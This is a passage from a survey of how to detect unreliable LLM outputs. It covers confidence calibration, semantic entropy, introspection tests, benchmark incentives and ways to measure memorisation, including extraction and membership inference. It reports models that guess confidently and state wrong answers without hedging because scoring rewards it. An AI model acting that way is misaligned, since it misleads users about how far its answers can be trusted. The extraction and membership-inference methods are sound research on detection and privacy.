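A user who doesn't ask for a percentage has to rely on hedges such as "I think". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but using hedges to rank answers gave an AUROC of only 0.56. Models also rarely pointed out that a question was incomplete, as when someone asks for a film's release date without naming a country. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

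### Agreement among sampled answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A simple confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a journal version, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in 2024. Computing semantic entropy takes three steps.

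1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a shortcut that compares each new answer with one member of each group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and

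H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Other versions weight the groups by token probabilities instead of counting answers.

Suppose ten answers about the treaty give 1648 seven times, 1649 twice and 1658 once. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Without the grouping step, the first ten answers would also score 3.32 bits if each were worded differently.

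Suppose all ten answers give 1649, which is wrong. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An error that the model learned from its training data, like aspirin's mistyped melting point, is not arbitrary and can appear in every answer.

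Semantic entropy can also be high when all the answers are correct. For example, a model asked repeatedly to name a noble gas may answer helium, neon and argon. Another drawback is the extra computation needed to generate ten answers instead of one. Structural biologists accept a similar increase in computation when they check whether repeated predictions of a protein's structure agree.

### Confidence in an answer and in the model's ability

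*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence that one response is correct from confidence that the model can solve the question. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts, its ability on that question is 0.6, but any single answer is either right or wrong. A reader deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs the first kind of confidence. The second kind is for deciding whether to make more attempts or send the question to a larger model.

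Confidence in ability and confidence in a single response need different scores. If s is the stated confidence and μ the share of attempts that succeed, the squared error for ability is (s − μ)². The average squared error for single responses is larger by μ(1 − μ), the variance of their correctness. In the example, stating 0.6 gives an error of zero for ability and 0.24 for single responses.

Yang and colleagues tested how well several signals predicted a model's ability, which they estimated from 100 answers per question. They asked the model for its confidence before it answered, so their yes-or-no question was whether it could answer correctly. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The table gives the Brier score for ability on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Recalibration here means adjusting the numbers on training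 questions without changing their order.

| Source of the confidence | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.181 |
| Stated probability | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probability of "Yes", recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
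| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The paper compares its methods with the random number, which is easy to beat. Always stating 0.5 scores 1/12 lower, which gives the second row. The raw stated probabilities of Olmo and Qwen were worse than always stating 0.5, while those of gpt-oss-20b were good, so a developer has to test stated confidence on the particular model. The probe did well on all three and takes less computation than generating one token, but it needs access to the model's activations and questions with known answers to train on.

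The distinction matters when a system makes several attempts. Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the probe's imperfect estimate of ability had a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.154 for predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right.

### Training a model to predict its accuracy

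Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when developers train them to report their own accuracy. Ten small open models had to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, a set of medical exam questions, and a program that generated arithmetic problems. Two of these sources had both four-option and ten-option versions, which made five data sets.

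The researchers split the questions by topic. In MMLU-Pro, for example, the training topics included biology, law and physics, and the test topics were computer science, history and philosophy. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and output consistency as

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Output consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

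Yax and colleagues gave each model a small set of extra trainable weights and a probe after its last layer, then trained both to bring the probe's output close to the model's accuracy. The retrained network could no longer answer questions, so a user would have to run it alongside the original.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and data set. The difference reflects the switch from stated percentages to a probe as well as the training. An untrained probe gives arbitrary output, so there was no exact baseline.

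For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, however, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many of these questions the model consistently chose the same wrong option, and the trained confidence was far too high. The confidence also never fell below 25%, the expected score from guessing randomly among four options, although accuracy on many questions was lower.

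On arithmetic the result was the reverse. The same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training topics included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers, so the test was much closer to the training questions than philosophy is to physics. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency more than accuracy.

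They checked this explanation by measuring how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the trained confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

The link with consistency appeared early in training. On the academic and medical questions, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics. This pattern also suggests that they generalised the rule that consistent answers tend to be right, and memorised many of the exceptions.

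That rule is useful because a good model's consistent answers are usually right. But the resulting flag, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats confidently on unfamiliar topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, since a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. They tested small, compressed models that answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

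### Whether models can introspect

Some researchers claim that language models can observe their own internal states, which would give stated confidence a firmer basis. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested this by injecting activation patterns that represent concepts into Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject such "thoughts". On some trials the models reported an injection and named the concept correctly, as when Claude Opus 4.1 identified "all caps".

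Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that evidence of this kind does not establish introspection. They set two conditions for it. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "my answer was a guess", instead of merely being affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold would detect many injections without introspecting.

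An earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues failed the first condition. They computed labels for sentences from a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict those labels from examples. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the numbers that represent the input before the first layer processes it. When they instead derived labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

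Lindsey's test meets the first condition, because an injection changes nothing in the prompt. However, every injected trial was also unusual, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change the activations. The original result held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, with few false alarms on normal trials, but both models often reported an injection on the new trials too. When the models could also choose "manipulated through the prompt", neither reliably distinguished the two kinds of manipulation.

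Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. They also discuss stronger evidence from Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information. This shows that the model has some special access to itself, but it might be simulating its answer rather than observing its own state.

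A confidence signal can be useful without introspection if it predicts errors on a fair test. Whether the model introspects matters when someone treats "I am sure" as evidence in its own right. If the model says this based only on how hard the question looks, a separate classifier could supply the same information. More direct evidence may come from the model's activations, where researchers have found features that respond to familiar names.

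### Why models guess

A model could have a good internal signal of its confidence and still guess, because most tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model to give Kalai's birthday only if known. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a random date has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing is better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

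Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong. The second model has the higher accuracy, at 68% compared with 60%. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the first model scores 60 and the second 36.

A penalty can be set to match any confidence threshold t. If a wrong answer costs L points and a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

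p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The penalty must therefore be L = t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only when p is above t. This penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argue that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Once the instructions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini also became more accurate than o4-mini.

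In the same paper, four leading models answered each of 4,326 questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple method reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also the number of right ones, so a developer who reports only accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

Better tests would not remove every cause of guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model trained only to predict text should have an error rate on facts at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These one-off facts resemble the rare examples in Feldman's argument, which a model can get right only by memorising them. Later training can teach the model to abstain on them instead of guessing.

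Developers can also build the incentive into training. Kalai and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues, who train models to reason about their uncertainty. One reward that encourages honest confidence is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and 0.20 for stating 1. A reward for correctness alone would be 0.60 in both cases, so it doesn't encourage honest confidence. With honest confidence, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model still does best by giving its most probable answer. However, such training can only use the signal the model has, and the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar topics that signal is mostly consistency.

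### How often frontier models abstain

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. The company reported that when the test began in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The real improvement is probably larger, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

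Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy, 79%. Together the two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the other 9%. So when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%.

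A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In an earlier version of the ranking, a model with about a billion parameters came first, at 1%.

The net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold. For a user who needs 90% confidence, the penalty is 9 points, and the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than never answering. The model might abstain more if the question stated that penalty, but these figures don't show whether it would, and they don't measure calibration.

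### Agents that act over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that plan a task, use tools such as search engines and act on the results over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that good calibration at each step does not give a calibrated confidence for the whole task.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a correctly stated 95% chance of being right, and the task succeeds only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If every step fails in the same 5% of runs, the chance is 95%, and if no run contains more than one error, it is 50%. The step confidences are the same in all three cases. In real agents the errors are linked, because each step builds on the output of earlier ones.

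Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and measured calibration at several points during the runs. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining the measurements from all points also hid overconfidence late in the runs, much as good overall calibration can hide an unreliable subgroup.

Some of an agent's uncertainty also comes from outside the model, as when a search tool returns an outdated page. A confidence score at the end of a run may come too late, because the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the important quantity during a run is how much intervening now would improve the outcome. This differs from the chance of failure, because intervening gains little if the task would fail either way.

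## Measuring whether an output was memorised

Even a good confidence score does not show whether a model's answer came from generalisation or memorisation. Researchers can test for memorisation in several ways, but the tests rely on different definitions of it and can give opposite results for the same sentence.

The most common definition of memorisation is verbatim extraction. A tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix p and a continuation s, and gives the model only p. The passage counts as memorised if the model produces s word for word or, in a graded version, if P(s | p) exceeds a chosen threshold m.

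Counterfactual memorisation puts a number on the chemist's thought experiment of deleting aspirin's row and retraining:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

If accuracy on an example is 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.20 when it is not, the score is 0.75, so most of the success depends on that example. If the figures are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.02, and the other data were enough for the model to get the example right. A user with only the finished model would see an accuracy of 0.95 in both cases.

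Prior-aware memorisation adds a condition to extraction. The continuation must also be much more likely after its own prefix than after other text:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

where P(s) is the average probability of s after random prefixes and n is a second threshold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text the probability p(x) can compress it to about −log₂ p(x) bits. Their measure is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

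mem(x) = max(0, log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)])

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If both models give it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model has memorised none of it.

Suppose a model correctly completes four texts that all occur in its training data.

| Text | Extraction | Counterfactual, one copy removed | Prior-aware | Compression |
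|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase from countless letters | Yes | No | No | No |
| A line of a famous poem, from thousands of websites | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the reference model knows the poem |
| A phone number from a single page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reference model has not seen the page |
| 27 × 14 = 378, from a single worksheet | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the reference model can multiply |

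The poem scores near zero on the counterfactual measure because thousands of other copies remain when one is removed. Removing every copy would give a high score, so a tester has to decide what counts as one example.

### What a successful extraction shows

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorised text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data and when the prompt is longer. A model that cannot continue a passage from ten words may therefore continue it from a hundred. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it. It adds that estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% and depend on very specific experimental conditions.

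A successful extraction can also mislead. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. With this method, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained, so success with this method is not evidence of memorisation.

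To distinguish memorisation from ordinary prediction, Cooper and colleagues compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from newer articles. The model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. When the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single newer passage it reproduced turned out to contain text from its training data.

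The same comparison can judge one passage. If k of N unseen passages have a probability at least as high as the passage in question, its p-value is

(1 + k) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the tested passage, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee requires the tested passage and the comparison texts to be alike in everything except whether they were in the training data. Someone who tests 5,000 passages at the 1% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the model has memorised none of them.

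To study whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared them with newer books by the same authors. They first had to remove quotations from older works, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel. They found that passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability under Llama 3.1 70B than anything in the newer book. This threshold was only 10⁻²¹, but over 50 tokens that is a geometric mean of 0.38 per token, which is high for the exact wording of a novel.

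Nobody could extract a passage at that threshold by repeated sampling, because they would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to recover 12.3% of the book. A developer worried about what users will see needs this smaller figure, and the larger figure is the relevant one for estimating what the model has stored.

### Why retraining is rarely possible

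Measuring counterfactual memorisation exactly requires a new training run for every example. A design that needs less compute trains many models on random halves of the data, so that each example is in about half of the training sets and every model helps to score every example. This still takes a lot of compute. With 100 models that each get an example right or wrong, the score of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.13. The score of 0.02 has a margin of about 0.09, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

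In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for a related purpose, but the largest had only about a billion parameters. The developer of a leading model could hardly afford a hundred more full training runs, and outsiders usually have neither the computers nor the data.

### A ratio in place of retraining

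Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed the prior-aware definition as a substitute that needs no retraining. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

A continuation can be likely because it is common in text generally or because it is associated with the prefix in particular. After "The murder was committed by", a model may write "John Doe" just because it is a common placeholder name.

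Suppose two continuations each have a probability of 0.8 after their own prefixes. The first has an average probability of 0.4 after random prefixes, so its ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and it is just a common continuation. The second averages 0.0001, which gives a ratio of 8,000, so it depends strongly on its prefix. To estimate the average, Tiwari and colleagues prompted the model with 5,000 random sequences from its training data. They set each model's threshold n from its ratios on stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon".

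The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences from Wikipedia articles, with both scores on logarithmic scales. Computing the counterfactual score meant retraining a model of 124 million parameters without each sequence in turn. With only 50 sequences, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.54 to 0.83, so the ratio can rank sequences roughly but can't replace the counterfactual score.

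Tiwari and colleagues then tested two older families of open models, OPT and LLaMA. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the extraction criterion labelled as memorised looked merely common. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them politicians, celebrities and countries. It was still about 40% in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data. For developers who edit a model's weights to suppress recitation, removing one source does little when the continuation is common everywhere.

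A high ratio is weaker evidence than a low one. The number 378 rarely follows random text but is very likely after "27 × 14 =", so its ratio is very high even if the model did the multiplication. A high ratio shows that a continuation is specific to its prefix, which is also true of many answers that a model works out.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, samples of its training text and a known passage to test. Tiwari and colleagues have not adapted it to chatbots, whose later training changes the kind of text they assign high probability to.

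### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues used the compression measure to estimate a model's total capacity. They trained small networks on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a network stored was memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per sequence. As they added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 such sequences.

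At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised most of its data. But 3.6 gigabytes is still enough for thousands of complete books, and we can't tell from a model's capacity which texts it has memorised. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, since the networks in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters.

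Networks trained on real text memorised individual samples less once the data exceeded their capacity, and they began to perform better on new text. When the training sets were large and free of duplicates, the networks reproduced training text and unseen text at nearly the same rate. Morris and colleagues conclude that every successful extraction in that setting came from generalisation.

Cooper and colleagues object to treating extraction as unreliable in general, and their results support this objection for larger models trained on ordinary web data. OLMo 2 32B reproduced long passages from its training data many times more often than passages it had not been trained on. The two findings are compatible because real training data contain repeated text, and a large model can store some of it.

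### Guessing what was in the training data

The simplest membership inference method flags every text that the model predicts unusually well. Stronger methods train reference models with and without the text and check which group the model under test resembles.

Hayes and colleagues tested one of the strongest membership inference attacks, LiRA, with 128 reference models for each target model. When the target models saw each example once, as is common for large models, AUROC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Training a smaller model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

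Morris and colleagues predict that, for the average text, the simplest method does no better than chance on models trained with at least 100 tokens per parameter. Repeated texts are easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly inserted scientific papers into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, their flag began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight repetitions, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

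Combining evidence from several documents also makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on a collection. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 documents, each paired with a similar one the model never saw, are enough to detect such training 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. This requires a reference model whose training differed only in the inserted documents. If the reference is instead the publicly released model from before that training stage, the test needs 87 pairs.

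Correctly guessing that a text was in the training data doesn't prove that the model can recite it. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference scored 0.97, where random guessing gives 0.5, although the networks could not reproduce any of the training sequences. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a training example and how easily they could extract it. Training on a text can make it slightly more predictable to the model without making the model able to recite any of it.

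Training on related text can produce the same signal as training on the text itself. For the scientific papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the gain in predictability from training on other papers was almost twice as large as the extra gain from training on the paper itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied news articles that appear in slightly different versions on several sites. They set a detector to a 1% false-alarm rate using models trained on neither the article nor its variants. When the training data contained variants but not the article itself, the detector flagged the article 99.7% of the time. Looser variants still caused false alarms when close duplicates were removed before training. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original had a much smaller effect.

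A positive result therefore means the model trained on this text or on something very similar. That may be enough for the chemist, who wants to know whether the model could have memorised the answer, but not for a court deciding whether a company copied one publisher's version.

### Tracing an output to its source

When the training data are public, a tester can search them for the longest runs of words that also occur in an output. Banaei and colleagues checked whether their documents were new to OLMo 2 by searching about 9 terabytes of data for shared runs of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents.

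As with benchmark questions, a match between an output and the training data shows that the model was exposed to the text. Longer and rarer matches are stronger evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found that models also reproduce ten tokens of text they have never seen, so a match of that length is weak evidence, but an exact match of 50 tokens is hard to explain without memorisation. Searching the training data misses reworded sources, and it cannot show which of many copies influenced the output or whether the model needed any of them.

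Influence functions, which IF-COMP uses to avoid retraining, more directly estimate how much an output depends on a particular training example. The estimate is only approximate, and it has to be calculated for every possible source.

### Small changes to programming problems

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for memorisation in eight open language models for code without access to their full training data. They assumed that performance on a memorised problem collapses after a small change, whereas performance on an understood one declines gradually. They paraphrased written instructions or gave variables random names, in increasing degrees, and measured

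sensitivity = the largest drop in performance between one degree of change and the next

If performance runs 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30, sensitivity is 0.53. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.50 in four equal steps, sensitivity is 0.10.

Across 19 benchmarks, the clearest sign of memorisation was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. StarCoder's developers had trained it on both APPS and CodeContest, but its sensitivity on CodeContest did not stand out, so low sensitivity doesn't rule out that a model was trained on a benchmark.

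Two benchmarks that programmers had long suspected of contamination had low sensitivity scores. Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-repair benchmarks, and CVEFixes, a set of security flaws, scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign of real generalisation, but they also suggest that a model may tolerate small changes to a problem because it has seen many copies of it. The scores could also be low because a model performs equally badly before and after the change.

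High sensitivity is ambiguous, like a drop in accuracy on reworded benchmark questions. In every model, sensitivity was higher for writing tests than for writing code, which may only mean that writing tests is harder. The study compares score distributions across models and benchmarks, so it can't show that a model recalled a particular answer.

### When image generators begin to copy

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, it learns to remove noise added to real images. A model that did this perfectly for a finite training set would produce only the training images. In practice, a model first learns to make new images and starts to copy the training images later.

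Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the number of training images. If copying starts after 100,000 steps with 10,000 images, it should start after about a million steps with 100,000 images. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), large image generators rarely copy mainly because their developers stop training long before copying would begin. Larger models start copying sooner. The rule describes the data set as a whole, so an image that occurs in it hundreds of times can still be copied early.

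The direct way to detect copying is to generate thousands of images and compare each with the training set. An image usually counts as a copy if it is much closer to one training image than to the next closest. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested a warning sign that requires no generated images. Loss curvature measures how sharply the training error bends as an image changes slightly. They tracked its average over the training images and over held-out images:

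relative gap = |training curvature − held-out curvature| / training curvature

On small pictures of faces, the curvature for training images rose well before copying began, so the rise alone was not a useful warning. The two averages separated when copying increased sharply, after about 100,000 steps for a model trained on 10,240 faces. In similar tests on small ImageNet photographs, the error on held-out images kept falling while the models memorised, so a developer watching only that error would have missed it.

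Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the gap passes a threshold, which the developer still has to choose. The curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it, so this works as a warning about the whole model but not as a way to flag individual images.

Generated images can also look original after memorisation has begun. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) repeatedly added noise to an image and let the model remove it, which pulls the image towards whatever the model has stored nearby. In one model that generates faces, only 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies of training images, but after 500 rounds more than 30% of the images had turned into training images. Some images settled on a picture that matched no training image, so settling alone does not prove memorisation.

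Most of these experiments used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Verma and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used generator. A score based on the same procedure detected 86.6% of the prompts that lead to memorised images while wrongly flagging 1% of other prompts. Its AUROC was 0.944.

### Which methods can judge a single output

| Method | What it needs | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
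| Extraction with a matched comparison | Token probabilities and similar unseen text | One passage |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Many retrained models | One training example |
| Prior-aware ratio | Token probabilities and samples of training text | One prefix and its continuation |
| Compression | Probabilities from the model and a reference model | One text, or the capacity of a model |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and, for good results, reference models | A collection, or one document if the model saw it several times |
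| Tracing | The training text | Whether a source for one output was available |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Repeated answers to altered problems | A model or a benchmark |
| Loss curvature | The model, its training images and held-out images | A model at one stage of training |
| Repeated noising and denoising | The model and, to confirm a copy, its training images | A model, or one prompt in the Stable Diffusion test |

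Someone with a single answer from a commercial chatbot can use very few of these methods, because the company may not disclose token probabilities or training text. They can search the web for the answer and reword the question, but neither test is conclusive.

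## Reading a model's internals for signs of recall or ignorance

Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can record its activations along with its answers. Researchers hope that these numbers look different when a model recalls an answer, works one out or has nothing to go on. To be usable as a reliability flag, such a difference should meet four conditions:

- It applies to a single output, not just to an average over many.
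- It still works on subjects and kinds of question that played no part in finding it.
- The model uses it, so that changing it changes the answer.
- It beats cheaper signals, such as token probabilities or the wording of the question.

A signal can predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use it, just as a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. But a signal that plays no part in producing an answer can't establish that the model recalled the answer, because recall is about how the answer was produced.

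### Probes, directions and features

A linear probe takes the list h of one layer's activations, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on cases with known labels, such as right and wrong answers.

A probe can detect something other than what its maker intended. If the wrong answers in its training data are mostly about chemistry, it may only detect chemistry. One control is a classifier trained on the text without the activations. Another is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance.

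Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used both controls to test whether probes can detect whether a text was in a model's training data. On one benchmark the best AUROC was 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. But the training texts were older than the others, and activations may reflect a text's age in ways that a simple classifier misses. On two collections where the developers had held some texts out of training, the best results were only 0.55 and about 0.6.

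Dai and colleagues also measured how well a probe and the model's own output layer could each predict the next token from the activations at each layer. In early layers, the probe had some success, while the output layer did worse than a fixed guess. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it.

A difference-of-means direction is simpler, because it needs no training. Researchers average the activations over two groups of inputs and subtract:

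r = average h over group A − average h over group B

Suppose each input has only two activations. If group A averages (3, 1) and group B averages (1, 1), then the difference r is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first activation. The further a new input's activations lie along r, the more the input resembles group A.

Single activations are hard to interpret, because a network seems to represent many more concepts than a layer has activations, with each concept spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features:

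h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and the number of active features, so only a few of the many thousands are active at once. People then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it most, a judgement that can be wrong.

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing its activations as it runs and checking whether the output changes. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction r to the activations h, which gives h + αr. They can ablate the direction by removing the part of h that lies along it, which turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4) in the example above. They can also patch in activations recorded from another input. A large enough push in any direction disrupts a network, so researchers need to compare steering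 along r with steering along random directions.

### Whether the model knows the name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that mark whether a language model can recall facts about a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other, and ranked each by its worst result among the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

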